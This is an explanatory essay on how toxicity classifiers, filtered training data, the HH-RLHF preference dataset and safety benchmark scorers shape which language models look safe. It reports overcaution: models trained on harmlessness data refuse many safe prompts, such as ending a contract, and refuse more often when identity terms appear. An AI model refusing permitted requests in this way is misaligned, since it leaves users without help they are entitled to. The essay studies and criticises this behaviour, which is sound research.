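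Researchers next used such labels to train models. Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, extra training on web documents from the non-toxic part of their data. Others built models to steer GPT-2 as it writes. In a method called DExperts, an "expert" model learns from non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" from toxic ones. For each possible next word *w*, the method computes

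P(*w*) ∝ P_base(*w*) × [P_expert(*w*) ÷ P_anti(*w*)]^α

where P_base is the original model's probability and α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the word "gay" is four times as common in the anti-expert's training comments, and the two models' probabilities reflect this. With α = 1.5, its weight falls to (1/4)^1.5, or one eighth, even in a sentence about a wedding.

A more direct method is to remove high-scoring text before training. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this to C4, a large collection of English web pages, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). With cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, they kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They chose Perspective over a classifier of their own because Perspective "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation".

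The test was RealToxicityPrompts. A model completes each prompt 25 times, Perspective scores the completions, and researchers report two figures:

- expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts
- toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one completion that scores 0.5 or more

Both figures depend on the highest-scoring of 25 completions, so they magnify false alarms. If Perspective wrongly gives 1% of harmless completions a high score, a model that never writes anything toxic still has a toxicity probability of 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

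The extra training cut GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23. Large developers adopted the same benchmark and scorer. Google, for example, used both for *GLaM* (2021), one of its largest models at the time.

The practice continued in 2026, when Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar repeated the DExperts experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. The expert and anti-expert had been trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, and Perspective had labelled the prompts and then graded the results. The share of completions that scored 0.5 or more fell from 4.2% to zero, which they report as a 100% safety rate. On prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements without slurs, the rate was 98.5%. They acknowledge that Perspective may struggle to detect such statements, so the ToxiGen rate may partly reflect hate that Perspective missed.

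### Why a shared error stays hidden

An invented example shows what happens when the filter and the test make the same mistakes. A model writes 1,000 passages, and its developers then retrain it on text that Perspective has filtered. The filter removes four fifths of the text that tends to score highly, whether or not it is harmful.

| Passages out of 1,000 | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
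| Harmful, high score | 20 | 4 |
| Harmful, low score | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless, high score | 30 | 6 |
| **Toxicity according to the score** | **5%** | **1%** |
| **Actual toxicity** | **3%** | **1.4%** |

The measured rate falls by 80%, while the actual rate falls by about half. Of the 40 high-scoring passages that were removed, 24 were harmless, but their removal still improves the benchmark result. The filter missed the ten harmful passages with low scores, and the test misses them too. Testing more passages would make the 1% figure more precise but would not correct these errors.

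Filtering with one classifier and grading with another helps only if the two make different errors. For one method, Welbl and colleagues filtered the model's output with their own classifier to avoid using Perspective for both tasks. But they trained it on Civil Comments, so both classifiers had learned from labels based on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

### What people found when they checked

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the models' output, with at least three annotators for each of 300 samples per model. Models with lower average scores from Perspective also wrote less that the annotators found toxic, so the methods did work and the field's apparent progress was partly real.

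The agreement did not hold for passages that still scored highly. After strong filtering, annotators judged most passages scoring above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of all passages scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Perspective's scores also differed from the annotators' ratings on dialect. When researchers prompted that model with tweets in African American English, 22% of prompts led to at least one completion with a high Perspective score, compared with 14% for tweets in the English more typical of white users. People who rated 100 completions for each dialect found similar, very low levels of toxicity in both.

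This check was not fully independent, because the annotators worked from slightly adapted versions of Perspective's own instructions. They could catch the classifier's mistakes, but not a fault in Perspective's definition of toxicity. They also often disagreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.48, far below the usual standard of 0.8.

### What detoxification cost some groups

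Two studies from 2021 measured how well "detoxified" models could still handle ordinary language from and about minorities. Both measured how badly a model predicts a text. Welbl and colleagues reported this as loss, while the other study reported perplexity, which grows exponentially with the loss. For a text of *n* words,

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | earlier words)

perplexity = exp(loss)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

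Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, detoxified GPT-2 in four ways, all based on Civil Comments labels. They tested the detoxified models on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English, on their equivalents in African American English, and on other tweets that mention a minority identity. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mention an identity.

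Stronger detoxification widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African American English and on white-aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English. At the strongest setting of one method, it was almost 400 times as high. The gap also widened with the strength of the other methods for which perplexity was measured. Human judges found that detoxified models' output went off topic more often after prompts in African American English.

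Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, in which dialect and identity words are associated with toxicity, as Sap and colleagues had found. This is probably right, but Xu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Some of the damage also came from training on news comments and testing on tweets.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern after filtering the training text itself. Their original model predicted text about actresses as well as text about male actors, but the filtered models did worse on the text about actresses. The original model also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, but filtering damaged performance on the Hispanic American text most. Filtering created new gaps and widened old ones. It also made the model worse overall. With the strictest filter, a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers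 it adjusts during training) predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

These were small models from 2021, and the figures do not show how large the effect is in current models. Welbl and colleagues also think a less biased classifier might avoid the trade-off.

### When Jigsaw changed the scorer

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users had no way to keep the old version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023, using the same text as in 2020. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, with about 10,000 moving from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moving the other way. The paper gives the net fall as 49%, although these totals imply 46%. Of the 25,000 full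 sentences that had scored in the top quarter of the scale, about 5,000 remained there.

They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time. Each model's original score dated from when it was added, so the ranking mixed different versions of the scorer. Rescoring changed the results of only 13 models, but 24 positions in the ranking changed. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place. The least toxic models stayed near the top, which suggests that the ranking was more reliable for large differences than for small ones.

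A method for reducing toxicity, published only months earlier, also scored better on the new version, with its expected maximum toxicity falling from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who compared a new model's current score with an old model's published score could mistake Jigsaw's update for an improvement in the model.

The newer scores may well be better, since slang changes and Jigsaw had biases to correct. But researchers could not tell how much of a change in scores came from the scorer without rescoring the old text, which will be impossible after December. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that researchers publish their models' output and the date of scoring, and that Jigsaw number its versions.

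### A word list made for a search box

Welbl and colleagues filtered C4, a web collection that had already been through a much simpler filter. Its makers had deleted every page that contained any word on a public list from Shutterstock, a stock photograph company. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company used the list to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. It chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and said that the answer was subjective.

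That question makes sense for a search box. Shutterstock loses little by never suggesting the word "sex", because customers can still type it. But a rule that deletes every page containing the word also deletes medical advice and court rulings.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the word filter to see what it had removed. They grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. They also used software to estimate the dialect of each page:

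| Estimated dialect | Share of pages deleted |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The software was trained on tweets, so its estimates for whole web pages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Among the identity words the researchers checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on deleted pages. The researchers also read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian". Of those that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian".

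The filter was also more likely to remove long pages. By the reported totals, it removed about 8% of pages but 21% of the text, so a deleted page averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for a page that stayed. A long article has more chances to contain a listed word, even if its subject is harmless. The list was originally used on search suggestions, which are only a few words long, so this problem would rarely arise there.

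The list did little to reduce toxicity. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from writing any word on it, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. The list is easier to criticise than Perspective because anyone can read it and see which words caused a deletion. Users of Perspective could see that it gave high scores to some dialects, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

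### The case for Jigsaw

Much of the evidence against Perspective exists because Jigsaw was unusually open. Its own researchers reported in 2018 that sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores, and Jigsaw then ran a public contest to reduce the problem. It also published datasets, descriptions of its models and tools for measuring bias. Members of the team worked on Goyal and colleagues' study, which found that annotators' identities affect their labels. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that closed competitors may be worse, since outsiders have far less evidence about them.

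Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on a realistic sample of tweets in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed academic classifiers. Researchers who rejected Perspective would often have ended up with a less accurate tool.

Jigsaw isn't solely to blame for the loop either. It offered Perspective mainly to help moderators review comments, to give commenters feedback and to let readers filter what they see. A moderator can overrule a bad score, but nobody sees the individual mistakes when researchers filter millions of documents automatically. Welbl and colleagues noted at the time that judging the output of language models was outside the tool's intended use. Still, Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw encouraged researchers to use the service, and it could easily have labelled each version.

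### What should replace it

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor, five technical and five about governance:

| Requirement | What a successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every result a fixed, citable version |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
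| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Report its performance separately for each language |
| Independence | Be open-source, free of any one company's control and separate from the systems it grades |
| Transparency | Open its model, training data and annotation scheme to outside inspection |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and preserve their disagreements |
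| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits and publish the corrections |
| Sustainability | Have several funders, so that one can leave without ending the service |

Hartmann and colleagues derived their list of requirements from the failures of one tool and have not tested any system against it. They recognise that some requirements also conflict with privacy. Scoring that depends on who is speaking requires personal data about people who may already be targets of abuse, and publishing annotators' demographics may identify them. Long-term funding is another unsolved problem, though there are partial precedents. Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, and Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Jigsaw could do something similar.

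Hartmann and colleagues have also preserved what they could of the old Perspective service. Between May and August 2026 they ran 77 datasets through it and obtained scores for about 5.9 million texts, nearly a third of them from Civil Comments. The archive contains the scores, the date of each request and identifiers that link back to the original datasets, but not the texts. Researchers can use it to study Perspective's errors or compare a new classifier with it, but not to score a new model's output or recover the versions of Perspective that earlier papers relied on, so Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines.

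Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, solves the problem of access, but Unitary trained it on the labelled data from Jigsaw's three contests. Unitary warns in the documentation that Detoxify scores swearing as toxic whatever the tone or intent. When a user asked where to set the cut-off and mentioned 0.7, a value they associated with Perspective, Unitary agreed that it was a good starting point. A study that filters text with Detoxify and grades the result with archived Perspective scores would rely on much the same judgements about what is toxic in both steps, even though the two programs come from different organisations.

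Breaking the loop therefore requires new judgements as well as new software. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025), for example, had people relabel 1,983 posts from Jigsaw's first contest, kept each annotator's answer and marked the words that caused offence. The set is too small to train a general replacement, but it could show where a classifier has merely learned Jigsaw's original labels.

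Guard models such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma avoid Jigsaw's definition in another way, by letting the user write the policy. The same model can then detect hate speech for one study and rudeness for another. This makes the choice of definition explicit, but only if researchers publish the exact policy and model version. Hartmann and colleagues find that researchers record these policies no more carefully than they used to record the version of Perspective.

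## What preference data for harmlessness teaches a model

Perspective scores one text at a time, whereas preference data records which of two responses an annotator chose. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, is one of the most widely used public preference datasets about safety. Its name stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the training method for which Anthropic collected the data.

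### How a choice becomes a reward

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the method. Their reward model gives every response a number *r*. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is then a logistic function of the difference between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

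If two responses, A and B, have equal rewards, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices annotators made become as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then uses the rewards to train the chatbot.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. It predicts the same choice between two excellent responses with rewards of 6 and 5 as between two terrible ones with rewards of −5 and −6. A comparison records which response the annotator preferred, but not whether either was acceptable. The reward model can recover some of this information by generalising. If annotators usually preferred refusals to burglary instructions, the model will give the instructions a low score even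 if they were once preferred to something worse. But this works only if annotators saw enough good responses.

Bai and colleagues also asked annotators how strongly they preferred a response, but used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences. The remaining preferences all counted equally, so a choice between a bomb recipe and a refusal had the same weight as a choice between two rude jokes.

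### How Anthropic collected the choices

Annotators on Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to make the model misbehave and picked the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from that response. The "harmless" response in each pair is the one the annotator did not pick.

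Bai and colleagues chose not to define harm and mostly left annotators to interpret "harmless", because they wanted to test their training method. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful for the effort as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. This was a reasonable choice for an experiment on a training method, but it makes the data less suitable as other researchers' standard of harmlessness, a use Bai and colleagues did not have in mind.

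The annotation was descriptive, in Röttger and colleagues' terms, because annotators gave their own views. But each choice came only from the person having the conversation. The group of annotators was also fairly small. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, though a larger group later did much of the harmlessness work. Anthropic picked its regular annotators for the quality of their writing. When its researchers judged about 320 pairs, they agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

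Anthropic collected the choices in three rounds, with better responses each time:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness choices | Harmlessness choices |
|---|---|---|
| An early model, before any training on these choices | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best of several attempts (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Chatbots trained on the choices and updated about once a week | 22,000 | None |

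About 95% of the harmlessness choices concern responses from the weakest model. As the chatbots improved, annotators compared increasingly good attempts to help, but very few of the improved chatbots' responses to harmful requests.

### What the "harmless" responses contain

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited HH-RLHF in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read the response that counted as harmless in each of about 4,200 conversations, a random tenth of the harmlessness data. They accepted the annotators' ideas of harm and checked only how the model handled the request.

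| Category | What the model did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declined for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstood, repeated the question, asked for more information or wrote nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

In one conversation, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The response the annotator chose as harmless asks whether the user has any homeless friends he could frame instead. The other response suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The annotator's choice is defensible, but the pair gives a model trained on it no example of a good answer.

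The percentages are approximate, because usually only one researcher labelled each conversation, and many labels changed when the researchers repeated some of the work. Their categories also have a gap. Some of the annotators' attempts to provoke the model were innocent, such as a question about what one would write with alphabet soup. An ordinary answer to that question is not a refusal, a failure or a harm, so it has no obvious category. But the gap would have to be very large to change the finding that good refusals were rare.

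The audit also found that the provocations ranged from jokes about farts to violent crime and bestiality, and that the data had no labels for how serious each one was. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, and "old", "young" and "American" more often in the helpfulness data.

### What small models learned from them

Chehbouni and colleagues tested what a model learns from these choices by training three older language models that had little safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then used direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same pairs without a separate reward model. The first step makes the quality of the preferred responses matter even more, because the model copies them even when they are only less bad than the rejected ones.

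The researchers trained three versions of each model: one on the helpfulness data alone, one on all of HH-RLHF, and one on a filtered copy that excluded conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms. They tested each version on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that may sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. They generated 25 responses to each prompt and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

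| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | All | 33.7% | 61.2% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% | 26.0 |
| Pythia | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 |
| Pythia | All | 16.0% | 44.2% | 28.2 |
| Pythia | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% | 22.2 |
| OPT | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
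| OPT | All | 26.0% | 62.5% | 36.6 |
| OPT | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% | 37.9 |

The harmlessness data made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts and write less toxic text when tested on RealToxicityPrompts. But the models also refused between a sixth and a third of safe prompts.

Some of these refusals look more like confusion than caution. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on all the data apologised, said it didn't understand and asked for a rephrased question, while the version trained only on helpfulness data answered. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of outputs from the GPT-2 model trained on all the data, compared with 0.1% for the helpfulness-only version. Almost half of the "harmless" responses in the dataset were failures of this kind, so the models had probably learned to reproduce them. The phrase search counted these replies as safe.

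### Do identity terms cause the refusals?

Chehbouni and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to treat certain identity terms as signs of harm. To test this, they inserted each of the 50 terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. The GPT-2 model trained on all the data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". After filtering, refusals fell for almost every term.

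However, besides breaking a link between identity and harm, the filter also removed some examples of refusing hateful requests. It removed 6,724 of 160,800 training pairs in total. How many of these came from the harmlessness data is not reported, but they could make up as much as 16% of it. The table shows that all three filtered models refused fewer unsafe prompts too, as one would expect from a loss of safety data. The difference between their refusals of unsafe and safe prompts hardly changed for GPT-2 and OPT and shrank for Pythia. Filtering seems to have made GPT-2 and OPT less likely to refuse in general, without making them much better at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

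A fairer test would compare the filtered data with a copy from which the same number of harmlessness pairs had been removed at random. If refusals of prompts about identity fell equally after training on either dataset, the amount of safety data would explain the change. The audit does not include this comparison, and Chehbouni and colleagues say they did not intend the filtered version as an improvement.

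The gaps between groups are better evidence because the same model answered the same sentences with only the identity term changed. The total amount of safety training therefore cannot explain why it refused 92% of one set and 20% of another. HH-RLHF could have caused the gaps through its uneven use of the terms, or it could have strengthened associations that GPT-2 had already learned from web text.

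Reward models show a similar problem. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models by having them score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models gave low scores to references to groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people, and the paper suggests harmlessness training as a possible cause. The question is artificial, since any group of people would be a strange answer. One model also ranked "pathologist" near the bottom, close to "killers", which suggests that it penalised words for their associations.

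### Is there a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness?

Anthropic's researchers found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Early chatbots told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy.

Bai and colleagues partly blame their own procedure for the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A flat refusal was enough to earn a high harmlessness score, and annotators steered each conversation towards the worse response. As a result, the data had few examples of what they called "hostage negotiation", in which the model explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. They recommended that others let annotators choose the better response instead. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), also attributes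 the tension to annotators rewarding evasive responses.

Papers that cited the work often left out this explanation. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed the 100 papers citing Bai and colleagues that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant. About half mentioned a trade-off, typically as a consequence of making models safe rather than of poor data. Fewer than half of the 100 were about safety. The audit lists only 16 that used HH-RLHF itself, eight for safety and eight to compare training algorithms. At least among prominent publications, the idea of a trade-off seems to have spread more widely than the use of the dataset.

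The term "trade-off" between helpfulness and harmlessness covers more than one situation. If a user asks how to poison a relative, no model can give the help requested and also avoid harm, and better data won't change that. If a user asks how to end a contract, a refusal makes the model less helpful without preventing any harm. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that the first conflict is real, but object when researchers use it to excuse failures of the second kind.

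Many requests fall between these cases, and a model cannot always tell which are dangerous. If it becomes more cautious, it will refuse more of the dangerous requests but also more of the innocent ones. How much helpfulness it loses depends on how well it can tell them apart, so the trade-off should shrink as models improve. Bai and colleagues' results fit this account. When they increased the weight of the harmlessness data tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness choices fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues still expected some tension to remain.

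### Where the data went next

The audit lists the reports on Llama 2 and Qwen, language models from Meta and Alibaba, among the later papers that used HH-RLHF for safety.

The list also includes BeaverTails, a dataset with more than 300,000 labelled pairs of questions and answers. Chehbouni and colleagues say it was built from Anthropic's data, and cite Anthropic's separate work on red teaming as the source. This suggests that BeaverTails reused the prompts that Anthropic's annotators wrote to provoke the model, rather than their choices between responses.

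BeaverTails collected new labels in two steps. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked answers to the same question, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The first step provides an absolute judgement of safety, which HH-RLHF lacks. About 45% of the preferred answers in BeaverTails are harmful, much the same as in HH-RLHF, but developers can use the BeaverTails safety labels to find and exclude them.

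The audit also lists the harmlessness questions in a test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour as derived from the dataset, but this link is doubtful. The test is part of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Bai and colleagues describe it as their own earlier work from 2021 and used it as an independent check on their reward models. Some of the same people made the test and the dataset, so the check was less independent than one by outsiders, but this doesn't mean that either was copied from the other.

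### Counting the values in preference data

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which human values such datasets contain. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for articles on "human value", kept 120 that seemed relevant to AI, and grouped the values discussed in them into seven categories. Five researchers then labelled each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF with one value. They agreed closely on a trial set of 200 items (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85).

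The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. When they checked 500 of its labels, they judged 84% correct. It was weakest on empathy and well-being. The results for the two most common values and the rarest one in HH-RLHF were:

| Value | Hand-labelled sample | Classifier, preferred responses | Classifier, rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
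| Information seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | 1.76% | 1.76% |

Justice was even rarer in the other two datasets, at 0.04% and 0.17%. Obi and colleagues conclude that preference data favour useful information over social and civic values, and worry that models trained on such data will handle ethical questions poorly.

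The last two columns show almost identical shares for the preferred and rejected responses, which should differ if the classifier measured what annotators favoured. The two versions of each conversation are the same until the final response, so the classifier seems to have detected what the conversation was about rather than what annotators favoured. It may often not have seen the final response, because it read at most 128 tokens (words or word fragments), and Chehbouni and colleagues count an average of about 155 tokens before the final response in HH-RLHF conversations.

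The hand labels raise the same doubt. The researchers put a question about which branch of the military is largest under "wisdom and knowledge". They put a request to make society less beneficial to women under "civility and tolerance", although the preferred response complied and they cite it as an example of unethical content in the data. The label shows that the exchange involved tolerance, but not whether the model's response was tolerant.

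The shares still indicate what the data covers. A model trained on few conversations about rights gets little practice with them, which is part of Obi and colleagues' concern. But the shares do not show that annotators cared little about justice. Testing that would require comparing the two responses in conversations where justice was at stake and counting how often annotators chose the fairer one.

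Obi and colleagues describe their list of values as primarily Western in focus, although their annotators came from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States. The list also has only seven categories, so any value outside them gets a share of zero, however often it appears in the data.

### One word for conflicting wishes

A more direct approach is to ask people what they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries wrote instructions for an AI model in their own words. One researcher coded every answer with an adapted list of values, and a second independently coded a tenth of them, with moderate agreement (kappa = 0.49).

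Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, and nobody opposed it. No other value reached a quarter of respondents. But people meant different things by it:

- Many just asked for facts or accuracy.
- Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- Some wanted all sides of a question, so that they could decide for themselves.
- Others wanted unpopular claims without "political correctness" or "censorship".

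A response that reports the expert consensus on a disputed subject would please the second group and might strike the last as evasive.

Of the 162 people who mentioned limits on what a model may say, 106 were in favour, 38 were against and 18 had mixed feelings. One respondent wrote that a book describing suicide methods had reduced their own suicidal thoughts, and that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. An annotator who picked the more cautious response in either case might have thought they were protecting someone like this respondent.

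The reward formula shows what happens to such disagreements. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A because it cites experts, and 40% prefer response B because it does not defer to them. The reward model fits these choices best when

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A chatbot trained hard enough to maximise this reward will nearly always give response A, so the minority will almost never get its preferred answer, rather than getting it 40% of the time. The difference in reward would also be 0.41 if every annotator were unsure and chose A 60% of the time, like the inconsistent annotators Ghafouri and colleagues describe, so the reward does not distinguish disagreement between annotators from uncertainty within each one.

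A reward model scores a response together with the prompt, so it could learn that swearing is fine in a requested story and wrong in a business letter, if annotators compared responses in both settings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore go too far when they argue that pairwise choices cannot capture conditions such as "unless the user asks for it". They also take chatbots' continuing factual errors as a sign that training fails to identify what people want, but developers may know that users want accuracy and still be unable to provide it. The survey shows that people's wishes conflict, but the answers averaged only 40 words and probably reflect what first came to mind.

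### Replacing annotators' choices with written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic responded to the problems with its harmlessness data by replacing human judgements of harmlessness with those of a model that follows a short list of written principles. It kept human feedback for helpfulness. Anyone can read and dispute the written principles, unlike the private standards of the annotators behind HH-RLHF.

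It is hard to tell how far other companies have moved in this direction. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that in 2026 most providers still depended heavily on human feedback, while one major provider used Constitutional AI, and that companies disclosed little about the process. A company that uses human feedback can still define harm by giving its annotators detailed rules, but outsiders cannot check those rules unless the company publishes them.

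Written principles also leave open the question of who writes them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that the list of principles draws on the United Nations' declaration of human rights and the work of AI laboratories, and that the only attempt they found to involve the public was limited to people in the United States. Some of the principles also still require a choice between responses, as the original task did. Under one, the model chooses the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience, even if both are offensive.

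## How inherited prompts and scoring rules decide which models look safe

A chatbot's score on a safety benchmark depends partly on which requests the benchmark's makers chose and what they meant by "unsafe", though people often treat the score as a property of the model alone. Researchers who reuse the benchmark inherit both decisions.

### The prompt set and the scorer

A safety benchmark has two parts. The prompt set is the list of requests. The scorer turns each response into a judgement, and it usually consists of a judge model, the instructions for that model, a scale and a threshold. Let *m*(*p*) be a model's response to prompt *p*, and let *S* be 1 if the scorer judges the response unsafe and 0 if not. Over *n* prompts,

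unsafe rate = (1/*n*) Σ *S*(*p*, *m*(*p*))

The prompt set determines which harms count towards a benchmark's score and how much. HarmBench, a public benchmark, has 400 requests, of which 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical and biological harm (Zhang, 2026, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*). Every request has equal weight, so copyright has almost twice as much influence on the overall score as chemical and biological harm.

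The scoring rule determines which responses count as unsafe. Suppose a user asks how someone could use security cameras to follow a neighbour's movements, and the model explains this in general terms and adds that it may be illegal. A rule that counts any answer to such a request as unsafe will fail this response, while a rule that counts only specific, usable details as unsafe will pass it. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether general information about a harmful act is itself harmful.

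### Five benchmarks taken apart

Two published benchmarks usually differ in both their prompts and their scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied the two separately. They chose five benchmarks that might be expected to give similar results, because all five took their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They then ran each benchmark's prompts with each benchmark's scorer, which made 25 combinations, including the five published pairings.

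They tested 13 open models: four general chatbots, three versions that people had altered to refuse less, and six that developers had trained further, for instance on finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same response. With each scorer on its own prompts, the results were:

| Benchmark | Judge model | What the scorer looks for | Average result |
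|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any sort of answer | 97% unsafe |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 57% unsafe |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | 20% unsafe |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Compliance with a request that breaks a policy | 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 |

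The 97% comes mainly from the scorer. JailbreakBench's scorer rated only about 12% of the same responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts unsafe, and the other three scorers gave rates of about 29%, 35% and 45%. Because the ForbiddenQuestions scorer rates almost every response unsafe, its results barely distinguish one model from another, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared models.

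Which scorer is stricter also depends on the prompts. StrongREJECT's scorer was harsher than HarmEval's on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts (45% and 35%), but much milder when each scored its own benchmark's prompts. So no simple conversion factor can turn one benchmark's results into another's.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the two influences by keeping the prompts fixed and measuring how much each model's unsafe rate varied between scorers, then doing the reverse. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. These figures would be larger if they included the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, so that extreme case does not explain the gap.

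The evidence that scorers matter more than prompts is weak. Scorers caused more variation than prompts in 8 of the 13 models, and a fair coin would come up heads at least that often 29% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of each difference gave *p* = 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the models are variants of others, so the 13 are not independent. Khan and Hadfield-Menell themselves call the comparison suggestive. The evidence that the scorer matters a great deal is much stronger, because the scorers disagreed about identical responses.

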